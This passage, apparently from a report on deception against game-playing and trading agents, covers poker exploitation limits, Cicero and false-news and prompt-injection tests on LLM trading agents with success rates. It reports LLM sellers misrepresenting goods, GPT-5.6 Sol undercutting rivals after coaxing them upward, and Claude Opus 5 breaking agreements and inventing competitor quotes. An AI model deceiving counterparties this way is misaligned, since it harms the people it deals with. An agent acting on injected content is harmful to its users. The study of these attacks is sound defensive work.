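The last row is the most relevant to deception. In step 4, Ataraxos multiplies each move's probability by roughly e^(Q / 0.02), where Q is the move's estimated value, then rescales. Suppose the policy plays move A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the search estimates B's value to be 0.02 higher. B's odds rise by a factor of 2.7, so Ataraxos plays it 64% of the time. Without the tie to the policy, only a much weaker pull toward random play remains, and 0.002 replaces 0.02 in the formula. The same difference in value makes B about 22,000 times as likely as A.

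The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. An agent that optimizes almost without restraint against this model does worse than one that doesn't search at all, because its moves fit quirks of its own policy that other opponents don't share. Tying the search to the policy limits this damage, much as quantilization limits the damage from a false estimate.

Search also helped in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Without search, the policy beat Niemeijer 26–21 with three draws, and beat two other leading players by wider margins. With search, the program beat Niemeijer 31–14 with five draws, although he had already played 50 games against the policy and learned some of its style. In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, the version with search also beat the policy alone.

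No one has trained an adversary against Ataraxos the way researchers did against KataGo. KataGo could beat professionals and still lost to those adversaries, so Ataraxos's result against Niemeijer doesn't rule out a weakness that 20 games were too few to reveal.

### A learned policy in a fast game

In the online game Generals.io, two players spread armies across a grid in half-second turns, each trying to capture the other's base. They see only the squares next to their own, so a player can feint on one side and attack on the other, or send an army around through territory the opponent can't see.

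Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy purely by self-play, with a reward only for winning. The policy beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 without using search. It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, a hand-written program that runs through about thirty kinds of plan in a fixed order, calculates routes and army movements, and tracks where hidden armies could be.

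A single pass through a network can evidently handle feints and hidden armies. But the policy's record doesn't show that calculating is a disadvantage in this game, because Human.exe differs from the policy in much more than planning, and Straka and colleagues didn't test a version of their own agent with search.

The network also seems to contain an estimate of where the enemy base is. Straka and colleagues divided the board into 64 patches and checked which patch got the most weight from one of the network's 56 attention heads, components that weigh different parts of the input. After first contact with the enemy but before the base was visible, this was the correct patch 32% of the time, against 1.6% for a random guess. It is unknown whether the policy uses this estimate to choose its moves.

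### Teaching an opponent a false pattern

As in matching pennies, equilibrium play wins less against weak opponents than it could. An agent that models its opponents to exploit their mistakes can win more, but an opponent can trick it by deliberately playing a misleading pattern.

In the one-bet poker game, the bettor can sometimes bait the caller without losing money. While the caller is calling half the time, a jack loses $1 on average whether the bettor bluffs or checks, so the bettor can bluff with every jack. A caller who keeps count will eventually conclude that calling is always right. The bettor then stops bluffing and earns an average of $1 a hand instead of $0.50, until the caller notices. If the caller starts folding to every bet, the bettor can go back to bluffing with every jack and again earn $1 a hand.

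Ganzfried and Sun describe this danger with a player who begins very cautiously, then turns aggressive once the opponent starts to exploit the caution. They add that a run of cards can create the same misleading impression by chance. Missing data makes the problem worse, because a player who folds doesn't see the bettor's card and so can't tell whether to count the bet as a bluff.

Small errors in a player's model of its opponent do little harm. If the caller thinks the bettor bluffs with 60% of its jacks when it actually bluffs with 45%, the caller will always call and lose $0.55 a hand, only $0.05 more than at equilibrium. Deception is harmful because it can make the error large.

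### Limits on exploitation

In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling warn that many opponent-modelling programs could do arbitrarily badly against an opponent they can't model. They propose a limit, ε, on how much an agent may lose compared with a safe strategy. With a limit of $0.10 a hand, the caller in the one-bet game may call at most 60% of the time. The caller then gains $0.10 against an opponent who always bluffs and loses $0.10 if that opponent has stopped bluffing.

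Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a different limit in 2015. As Milec and colleagues summarize it, an agent can track what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and risk at most that amount. For example, if the bettor checks a king, it earns $1 instead of the $2 it would average by betting. The caller is then $1 ahead of equilibrium and can call every bet for two hands, risking $0.50 on each. Constant bluffing costs the bettor nothing against equilibrium play, so the caller gains nothing it could risk, and the bait described above wouldn't work.

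A third approach, the *restricted Nash response*, assumes that the opponent follows the model with some probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. Setting p to 0 gives equilibrium play, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model. In larger games, values in between can gain a lot against the opponent while adding little exploitability. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) found that against one weak poker player, p = 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the exploitability of a full best response.

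Li and Huang's own program also checks each strategy before playing it. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in various situations, and acts on a frequency only when the evidence clearly distinguishes it from equilibrium play. Even then, it assumes the smallest deviation that fits the evidence. It then computes a restricted response, calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if that amount exceeds a fixed limit. A false model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's gains but can't push its expected loss over the limit.

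The test used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, and a deceptive opponent that plays badly in a consistent way until the program starts to exploit it, then switches to a best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

Caution also gives up much of the possible gain when opponents aren't deceptive. Against 24 weak opponents with fixed strategies, the program gained 0.209 chips a hand over equilibrium play, while a player who knew their strategies exactly would have gained 1.169. Weaknesses spread thinly over many decisions were especially hard to confirm. The program had begun to exploit only one of 12 opponents with such weaknesses after 800 hands, and seven after 5,000.

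These methods don't yet extend to the largest games. Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* that the methods normally start from a known equilibrium, which nobody can calculate for no-limit hold'em. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that the usual standard of safety is too strict for such large games, since even a program that isn't trying to exploit anyone may be exploitable.

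An agent can also learn to exploit opponents without calculating a response to an explicit model. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker network that reads a record of all previous hands against the same opponent. It earned roughly twice as much against weak opponents as the same network did when the researchers hid the record. The network made decisions the same way in both cases, so the gain came from the information in the record. But the hand-written weak opponents never changed their strategies, and an opponent who plays some hands to mislead the network might turn the gain into a loss.

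### Rock-paper-scissors contests

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks at random averages a score of 0 against everyone. Opponents' mistakes don't raise that average, so they give the player no gains to risk on exploiting them. A player who tries to win has to become somewhat predictable.

In 1999 and 2000 the games researcher Darse Billings held rock-paper-scissors contests for programs, with 1,000 rounds per match. Random play couldn't win because some entries were deliberately weak. Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first contest. It predicts its opponent's next move in several ways, such as counting past moves or finding the last time the recent sequence occurred and assuming that the same move will follow.

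As *Rock paper scissors algorithms* points out, an opponent can counter any such method, because it behaves predictably. Iocaine Powder therefore turns each prediction into several rules. Suppose it predicts rock:

- The simplest rule plays paper, which beats rock.
- If the opponent expects paper and plays scissors, the next rule plays rock.
- If the opponent expects that rock and plays paper, the third rule plays scissors.

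Three more rules start with the move an opponent might predict the program will make and apply the same reasoning to it. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* calls this scheme "Sicilian reasoning", after a battle of wits in the film *The Princess Bride*.

Each round, Iocaine Powder uses whichever rule would have done best so far. An opponent might play rock until the program settles on paper, then switch to scissors. Once the rule that chose paper has lost enough rounds, another rule has the better record and takes over. Random guessing is also an option, so the program can fall back on it if an opponent out-guesses the other rules. Iocaine Powder compares options before each move, but it judges them by past results and never has to work out what the opponent intends.

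*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tested modern learning methods against 43 programs from these contests. The table gives each player's average winnings over a 1,000-round match, its average loss to the program that beat it by the most, and the difference between the two.

| Player | Average winnings | Largest loss | Difference |
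|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second contest | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| Network trained against the 43 programs and a copy of itself | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Regret-minimizing rule that considers recent moves | 165 | 16 | 149 |
| Network trained only by self-play | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Random play | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| DeepNash's learning method | −10 to −5 | 20 to 40 | −50 to −25 |

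None of the learners beat the top two programs, which were more than twenty years old. The learner that came closest had the advantage of training against the same 43 programs it faced in the test. In a separate experiment, networks trained on 33 of the programs scored only 120 to 130 against the other ten, compared with 220 for a network tested on opponents it had trained against.

DeepNash's method aims for an equilibrium, and against this population it did no better than random play. If competition rewards total winnings against a mixed population, it will favor agents that take some risk to exploit weak opponents.

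Using more information increased that risk. Lanctot and colleagues tested one regret-minimizing rule with different amounts of memory. With no memory of particular sequences, it won 63 on average, and its largest loss was 22. When it kept separate statistics for each possible pair of moves in the previous round, it won 168, and its largest loss was 48. With the last two rounds, it won only slightly more, 174, but its largest loss rose to 100. Because the rule stayed the same, the added risk came from the information it used.

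Lanctot and colleagues gave Chinchilla the list of past moves and asked it to predict the next one. Their program then played the move that beats the prediction. The largest version, from 2022, had no training for this task. It lost to Iocaine Powder by only 29 points on average, while the smallest version lost by 323. Its largest loss was 46 points, but it could lose far more because its play contains no randomness. An opponent with a copy of the model could predict every move and win all 1,000 rounds.

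### Games with talk

Negotiation gives a liar a more direct way to influence an opponent. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players make private promises, then write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Meta's program Cicero (2022) combined a language model with a planning system. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game.

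Meta's developers explained why they didn't rely on a policy that imitates how humans move after a given conversation. A player could tell the policy that they were glad it had agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In the training data, people sent such messages only after a real agreement, so the policy might make the move even if nobody had agreed to anything and the move was a blunder. The heuristic agent is easier to deceive here because its rule takes the message as an input.

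Cicero instead predicted each player's moves from the conversation and that player's interests, then chose its own moves in response. Milec and colleagues describe this adaptation to other players' assumed intentions as a crucial component. These calculations protected Cicero by letting it check what players said against their interests, though a lie that fit those interests could still deceive it. Cicero also stayed close to human styles of play, because a plan that assumes perfectly rational partners can fail with real people.

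Language models have had less success at poker. Murgoci and colleagues note that, in results available by May 2026, the models struggled to match specialized poker programs, especially against equilibrium play.

In the party game Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and pretend to be ordinary villagers, while the villagers vote on whom to eliminate. In 2023 Zelai Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that language models playing the game were biased in their choices. They had the model reason about who was lying and suggest several actions, then let a policy trained by reinforcement learning choose among them. This combination beat agents that relied on the language model alone. Villagers have little to go on besides what other players say, so they can't protect themselves by ignoring it, as the traders could by skipping a price level.

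## Language-model agents given false information

A language-model trading agent is a program that gives a language model prices and news as text, then carries out the trade given in the model's reply. Some brokers now let customers connect these agents to their brokerage accounts. Anyone who can post to a source the agent reads can try to deceive it.

Language-model agents are hard to classify as explicit optimizers or heuristic agents. A model that answers at once applies a learned rule. One that first writes out the likely results of buying and selling seems to compare them, though the written reasoning may not determine the trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes tests in which models' explanations of which inputs mattered didn't match what drove their answers.

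### False news and a single trader

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent received a stock's price and technical indicators, its own position and news, and replied with an order to buy, sell or hold. They added one false item and counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. They collected roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. When they reran the agent 150 times with nothing added, no decision changed.

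False news succeeded 62% of the time. Injected instructions, which order the agent to abandon its policy, succeeded 14% of the time, or 16% excluding those aimed at tools this agent didn't have. The agent's task is to react to news, and an order to abandon its policy conflicts with that task. Among the types of false news, invented facts worked best, at 79%, and vague claims about market mood worked worst, at 51%. Two short false reports about executives changed the decision on every stock in every trial. Stories about a different company succeeded only 7% of the time, so the agent did check which company a story was about.

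A report's success depended heavily on signs of credibility. In five tests of each wording on one stock, removing either the named source or the urgent tone from one of the two reports cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. A liar can easily add both features. Real breaking news also has them, so an agent that ignored such reports would miss true ones.

The attacks' success also depended on what the agent already planned to do. Fake indicator readings succeeded 91% of the time when the agent was otherwise going to hold, but 12% when it was going to buy, because its real indicators already supported buying. The average success rate was 28% under cautious trading settings, compared with 70% under aggressive ones. Under the cautious settings, no attacks succeeded on the three stocks where the agent planned no trade, but 70% succeeded on the two it planned to buy.

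The 62% figure is probably too low, because in these trials a label marked the false item as adversarial. In a smaller test of strong attacks, the researchers removed the label and put the item at the top of the feed as an ordinary headline. The item then changed between 46% and 72% of each model's decisions, across four models from three companies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of changed decisions rose from 0% with the label to 46% without it.

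### Changed decisions and lost money

False information can leave a trading agent better off. Wang and Saxena started their agent with $10,000 and ran it day by day through two months of real prices for six stocks. Repeated false good news left it with $1,309 more on average than it would have had without the false news. More than half of that gain came from one stock. Repeated false bad news left it with $309 less.

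Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, built an attacker that learns from its victim. It makes small changes to real news about Bitcoin, such as altering a figure or a cause, and favors the kinds of change that have already altered the agent's decisions. Over 60 days in 2023, 69% of the items the agent retrieved were false, and its decision changed 26.67% of the time. (The attacker could also edit the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Without this, the rate was 23%.)

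The agent still earned 22.27%, only slightly less than the 23.50% it earned with honest news. Under three rival attacks, it earned between 40% and 53%. The test covered a single asset over two months, so luck affects profits too much for them to be a good measure of resistance to lies.

In another version, the agent also received a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past. Its decision then changed only 18.33% of the time. But the share of false items it retrieved also fell, to 42%, so it may have improved mainly because it read less false information.

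### Open-ended and fixed-procedure agents

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of organizing an agent. An open-ended agent decides for itself which tools to use and when. A fixed-procedure agent also uses a language model at each stage, but it always analyzes, then decides, then places orders. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large stocks in a replay of one month's prices.

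| | Open-ended, no news | Open-ended, true news | Open-ended, false news | Fixed-procedure, false news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return for the month | 7.81% | 11.59% | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Annualized volatility | 13.70% | 30.19% | 18.49% | 8.48% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.33% | 4.67% | 4.92% | 0.99% |
| Average share of capital in use | 75% | 84% | 69% | 27% |

True news raised the open-ended agent's return by 3.8 percentage points compared with no news, and false news lowered it by 2.6. If these figures were typical, reading the news would raise the agent's average return as long as the news was false in fewer than about 60% of months. But the figures come from one month and don't account for trading fees. Ren and colleagues describe a test on more than 100 stocks over 20 years in which the reported advantages of language-model strategies largely disappeared.

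With false news, the fixed-procedure agent earned slightly more than the open-ended one, with less than half the volatility. Yan and colleagues suggest that its procedure partly protected it from the false stories, but that the stories still drove its decisions. The table has no run of this agent without false news, but in their other experiments it returned only 0.91% and 0.99% when it was not attacked. It earned far more with false news than without, so luck or a difference in setup are more likely explanations than resistance.

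The fixed-procedure agent's smaller bets could also explain its steadier results. Its largest holding averaged 13% of its portfolio, while the open-ended agent's averaged 41% under false news. If a false story led each agent to put that share of its portfolio into a stock that then fell by 10%, the first would lose 1.3% of its portfolio and the second 4.1%. A test that isolates the effect of the procedure would have to give both agents the same limits on position size.

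A fixed procedure can also fail badly. The agent that followed one lost 61% in the month when the researchers falsified its record of its own holdings. The record always showed that it still owned shares, so it kept selling and built up a huge bet on falling prices while the market rose. The open-ended agent was told instead that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying that stock and earned 9.83%. Because one lie led to selling and the other to buying, the test doesn't show which agent resists false records better, but it does show that a fixed procedure gives no protection if it relies on the false input.

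### Larger models and longer reasoning

Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest attacks on the larger GPT-4o and on GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on five stocks.

| Model | Invented facts | Claims about mood | Fake indicators | Fake agreement among sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
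| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

The larger model resisted fake indicators and fake agreement, which contradicted the real indicators it had received, but it had received nothing that contradicted the invented facts. GPT-5 did better against invented facts and ignored them on the two stocks it had no position in, but they changed 33% to 100% of its decisions on the other three. It did worse than GPT-4o against fake indicators. Each percentage is based on only 15 to 75 trials, so small differences mean little.

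KataGo's search could find some traps because everything relevant was on the board. But no amount of thinking will let a trader work out whether the police have arrested an executive.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models attempted economics exam tasks, some containing an irrelevant passage. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy to the passage as models that can't reason. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that long added text made models reason less and check their work less often. Telling them to check again recovered some of the lost accuracy. Neither experiment involved lies, but an agent that reads a busy news feed faces similar distractions.

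*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) summarizes research in which false premises cut models' accuracy by 10% to 72% on questions they could otherwise answer. Training models to reason didn't remove the problem, although reasoning models rarely gave in to pressure from a majority. Ren and colleagues report a test on prediction-market questions in which every model was overconfident and extra reasoning made this worse. Overconfidence matters in trading because an agent's stated confidence often determines how much it bets.

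### Adding other agents

A trading firm might have several agents examine the news before one of them trades. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements with a single agent, using the same final trader on eight stocks:

- In a *linear* pipeline, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader. Attacks succeeded 28% of the time.
- In a *star* pipeline, three analysts with different specialties report to an aggregator, which advises the trader. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time.
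- In a *debate*, three analysts exchange views for two rounds and the trader reads the record. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time, about the same as the 75% against a single agent.

The false story appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run of all three systems. In the star pipeline, the trader received a hedged summary and usually declined to act on it. In the debate, the analysts came to agree on the false story, and the trader treated their agreement as evidence. Without attacks, the star pipeline traded as often as the single agent, though on only one stock in eight, so its success wasn't merely due to trading less. Its aggregator can't verify a report of an arrest, so it may also discount true ones.

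In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that combine social media posts with company accounts and news. They injected false posts about Apple during one month of 2021. False posts that were randomly positive or negative did little harm, but when every false post was negative, a single agent's return for the month fell by 5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the share of false posts.

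The best defense used three coordinators. One compared company accounts with social media, another compared social media with news, and the third compared news with company accounts. A fourth agent combined their views and gave less weight to outliers. With this defense, the same attack changed the month's return by at most about one point. The third coordinator's forecasts barely moved, presumably because the attacker couldn't reach either of the sources it compared. The pattern held with a second small model, but the test covers one stock in one month and an attacker that never adapted.

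An attacker inside the system is much harder to stop. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) tested planted web content and tampering with an agent's instructions across four team structures. According to Ren and colleagues, attacks on the risk-management agent reversed its decision on at least 95% of the days when an attack was possible. Designs that relied on majority votes failed once the compromised agents formed a majority.

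### Marketplaces where agents deceive each other

In a shared marketplace, the false information can come from the agents themselves. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 100 agents trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. They then had each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, control 20 of the agents for another week, with ordinary instructions, deadlines, or instructions to exploit other traders.

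When the tested sellers had ordinary instructions, 15% of the deals they agreed to resulted in a recorded sale of an item that was unavailable or worse than described. Not all of this was deliberate, since every model sometimes promised one item to several buyers. Instructing the sellers to exploit others raised that share to 33% and their average weekly earnings from $20 to $33. The share under these instructions varied widely by model, with GPT-5.4 at 55% and GPT-5.5 at only 16%.

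Buyers had inspected the item in 356 of the 370 bad deals under these instructions. But the simulated inspection returned the quality stored with the seller's listing, so it couldn't expose a false listing. The researchers recalculated earnings as if each inspection had revealed the problem and the buyer had refused. Sellers told to exploit others would then have earned $18.18 a week, hardly more than the $17.65 with ordinary instructions. Inspections that didn't rely on information from the seller would therefore have removed most of the reward for lying.

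*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) sets up a market run by GPT-4o agents in which sellers earn the most by cheating unless buyers are likely enough to challenge them. For example, if cheating earns a seller an extra $6 and a successful challenge costs the seller $20, cheating is profitable only when the chance of a successful challenge is below 30%.

Newer models have competed in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which each model runs a vending machine and can email its rivals. In one run, reported by TechCrunch and quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 to undercut them.

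Vending Times reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the vending test with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the same tactic in another Claude model. Three models are too few to show that deception caused the higher earnings, and Opus 5 may also have run its business better in other ways.

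None of these experiments includes the strongest models available in December 2026. The vending tests come closest, but they mainly measure how much agents earn and how often they deceive, and don't isolate how well agents resist lies. The false-news tests mostly used small or older models. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that susceptibility to manipulation varies between models, so newer models may do better or worse than those tested.

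### Limits outside the model

A firm can also limit what an agent can do, regardless of the information it receives. Ren and colleagues describe a system in which the model only proposes a trade, and ordinary software checks the agent's identity, mandate and approvals before executing the order. In a test of 36 attacks meant to cause unauthorized actions, an agent without this layer accepted all 36, and one with the rules written in its instructions accepted 20. The system with separate checks accepted none and still allowed all eight legitimate trades. However, these checks wouldn't stop a permitted trade based on false news.

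Limits on position size can reduce the damage in that case. Wang and Saxena found that a successful attack typically led their agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. If the stock then moved 10% against the agent, it would lose $1,600. Capping any trade based on an unverified report at 5% of buying power would reduce that loss to $100. The cap works even if the agent doesn't detect the lie, but it reduces gains from true reports by the same factor. The firm could lift the cap once an independent source confirms the report, though by then faster traders may already have moved the price.

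## Deceived trading programs in real markets

The experiments on language-model agents used replayed prices and simulated shops, but trading programs have also acted on false information in live markets. Court records and public transaction data sometimes show how much this cost, though trading firms seldom reveal how their programs make decisions.

### False news in 2013 and 2025

On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. Prices recovered within minutes once the agency and the White House denied the story, so most shareholders lost nothing, but those who sold during the fall and bought back later lost money. A fund that sold $10 million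 of shares at 1% below the earlier price and repurchased them after the recovery would have lost about $100,000, and whoever traded with it would have gained that amount.

Many traders blamed programs that scan headlines for words such as "explosion" and sell automatically. Such a program would be a heuristic agent. But other programs sell because prices are falling, and no public record distinguishes the two kinds' sales or shows what either kind computed. Twitter introduced two-step login a month later, which made accounts harder to hijack but didn't help programs check whether a post was true.

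On 7 April 2025, with markets falling steeply over new US tariffs, posts on X claimed that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said the president was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. CNBC aired the claim, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500 swung from more than 4% down on the day to more than 3% up, adding roughly $2.4 trillion, then lost most of that within minutes when the White House called the story false. The posts seem to have garbled a television interview in which Hassett said only that the president would decide. If so, the claim was an error, not deception. A program that waited for a second source would still have bought, because both outlets were relaying the same posts.

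Two days later the president announced a 90-day pause for most countries other than China, and the index closed up 9.5%. An agent that had learned from the false report to ignore all news of a pause would have missed one of the largest one-day gains on record.

### Spoofing and the flash crash

Official findings on spoofing describe the spoofer's program in much more detail than the programs it fooled. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, used a program that placed large orders to sell S&P 500 futures a few price levels above the best offer. It moved the orders whenever the price moved, so they rarely traded. The orders made selling pressure look heavy, and Sarao could profit when traders and programs that read the order book reacted. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and agreed to give up $12.9 million in gains.

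US authorities also accused him of contributing to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. They alleged that his orders at times made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book that day. But he had switched the program off about five minutes before futures prices reached their lowest point. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later reconstructed the crash and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it. He may still have made a fragile market slightly worse.

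The regulators' report of September 2010, written years before Sarao's arrest, focused mainly on a program that nobody had deceived. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion, and its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands twice in a minute, volume is 20,000 and such a program sells 1,800 contracts instead of 900, even though no new buyers have arrived. This heuristic agent failed even though its data was accurate, because volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb.

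Regulators responded with automatic pauses for stocks whose prices move too far too quickly, and in July 2010 Congress banned spoofing by name. In 2019 the high-frequency firm Tower Research Capital admitted that three of its former traders had spoofed futures markets, costing other participants $32.6 million. The settlement doesn't show whether the programs that lost this money were optimizers, or whether their owners changed them.

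### What the Korea Exchange stopped showing

Eun Jung Lee, Kyong Shik Eom and Kyung Suh Park (2013) had better data from the Korea Exchange, which covered every order and identified the account behind it. At the time, the exchange published the total number of shares in buy and sell orders, including orders so far from the current price that they were unlikely to trade. Suppose there are 10,000 shares on each side. A trader who posts a buy order for 20,000 shares far below the current price makes demand look three times as large as supply, then sells shares at the higher price that results and cancels the order.

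About half of the spoofing orders accompanied day trading. Spoofers tended to target volatile, low-priced shares in smaller companies with less transparent management, and they made substantial extra profits. After the exchange stopped publishing the totals, spoofing fell drastically.

This is the closest real counterpart to hiding part of the order book in a simulated market, and the result was similar. The exchange removed one input without changing how traders made decisions, and most of the spoofing stopped. But the records date from the early 2000s, and many of the deceived traders were probably people. The fall in spoofing also doesn't show that honest traders earned more without the totals, which also contained some true information.

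### How a sandwich bot calculates

The programs' calculations are easier to reconstruct on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger. Every 12 seconds, the network picks one participant, called a validator, to add a block of transactions. Orders are usually visible to the public before they enter a block, so a bot can work out how an order will change the price and time its own trades accordingly. In a *sandwich*, the bot buys just before someone else's purchase and sells just after.

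Many of these trades go through a pool of two currencies, which sets its price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) and 1,000,000 tokens, and a trader is about to spend 100 ETH on tokens. A bot first spends 50 ETH and gets 47,619 tokens. The trader's purchase pushes the price up further, and the bot then sells its tokens for 59.7 ETH, a profit of 9.7 ETH before fees. The trader gets 9% fewer tokens than without the bot.

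The bot can repeat this calculation for many purchase sizes, choose the most profitable, and make no trade if none makes money after fees. This makes it almost a pure explicit optimizer, and anyone who knows the calculation can design an order that the bot will calculate to be profitable.

### Bait that looks profitable

In early 2021 a developer did this with a token that recorded full transfers but delivered only a tenth of the amount due to anyone except its owner. The bots calculated their profit as if the token were ordinary. Within hours the developer had taken 68 ETH and then another 35 from one operator's bots, and later took smaller sums from about 17 other bots. A court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), cites press coverage that put the profit at $250,000. Operators kept their optimizers but corrected the model of the world the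 optimizers used, and as they got better at detecting such tokens, the takings fell within days.

Deceivers adapted too. Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025), in *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, searched 65.8 million transactions sent to 6,554 bots between January 2021 and May 2025. They found 104 attacks on 36 bots, with total losses of about $2.76 million. In each attack, the attacker created an opportunity that looked profitable and used a program the attacker controlled. When a bot took the opportunity, that program sent the bot an instruction to transfer its funds. The bot carried out the instruction because it checked only whether its own operator had started the transaction, and the operator had.

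In these attacks, the bot entered the trade because of its calculations but lost its money because of a fixed permission rule. A more thorough optimizer might have simulated the whole transaction and seen its balance fall, but a better permission rule would also have prevented the loss. Most of the attacks used malicious tokens, which operators can learn to screen out. A later version used ordinary tokens and hid the trap in the address where the bot had to send a refund, which the usual checks didn't cover.

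Only three of the 104 attacks had been publicly reported, so the public record misses most failures. Successes are even harder to count, because a bot that recognizes bait and declines it may leave no transaction. Owners had also obscured the code of six of the ten most active bots and kept the source code of all 36 victims private. This secrecy can hurt the owners, because it also hides flaws from the people and tools that might have found them. Yang and colleagues' tool flagged 1,046 of the bots as vulnerable and produced a working exploit for 394 of them in a private copy of the blockchain.

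### The $25 million case

One incident cost far more than all of those attacks together. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno with fraudulently obtaining about $25 million from trading bots in about 12 seconds, according to the IRS's *Two brothers arrested for attacking the Ethereum blockchain* (2024). A judge has since acquitted both. The indictment, as the defense filing quotes it, gives this sequence for April 2023:

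1. The brothers, who ran validators, submitted eight transactions designed to attract sandwich bots.
2. The bots calculated that they could profit, and offered to spend about $25 million on thinly traded currencies just before those transactions and sell just after. (The defense says the currencies were widely traded.)
3. An intermediary called a relay held the proposed block and was supposed to keep its contents hidden until the validator had committed to it. A software flaw led the relay to release the contents in response to an invalid signature.
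4. The brothers let the bots' purchases stand but replaced their own eight transactions with new ones, in which they sold the same currencies that the bots had just bought.
5. The bots' final sales could not go through, and they were left with currency that was "effectively worthless".

DL News' *Court dispatch* describes the switch as turning a purchase into a sale. In the example pool, suppose the trader's order to spend 100 ETH becomes a sale of 1,000,000 tokens. The bot has already paid 50 ETH for its tokens, which bring in only 12.2 ETH after the sale. It loses 37.8 ETH, and the seller receives that much more than if the bot had not traded. In a pool that initially held little, nearly all of the money would have come from the bot.

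The bots calculated correctly for the order of trades they expected. Their owners had set conditions so that the first purchase would go ahead only if the bait and the final sale followed immediately. But a transaction can't check what comes after it in a block, so the bots presumably depended on the relay and other intermediaries to enforce the order. A heuristic agent that bought ahead of every large purchase would have lost money in the same way. One that never put more than a small share of its capital into a thinly traded currency would have lost little, whether or not it calculated anything else.

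DL News reports that the software's developers released a fix within 24 hours. The brothers' criminal trial lasted a month and ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them. She found no evidence of a material misrepresentation and noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Martin Linen Supply*, prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal that a judge grants after a hung jury, so the criminal case is probably over.

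The ruling concerns the legal definition of fraud. On the prosecution's account, the brothers still deceived the bots by deliberately giving them a false expectation. Sarao's fake orders broke a specific law, but bots on Ethereum may have to rely more on their own defenses. Bot owners are also reluctant to discuss losses. Pearl (2026) reports in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million* that only one of the three alleged victims ever came forward.

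### Which bots stayed in business

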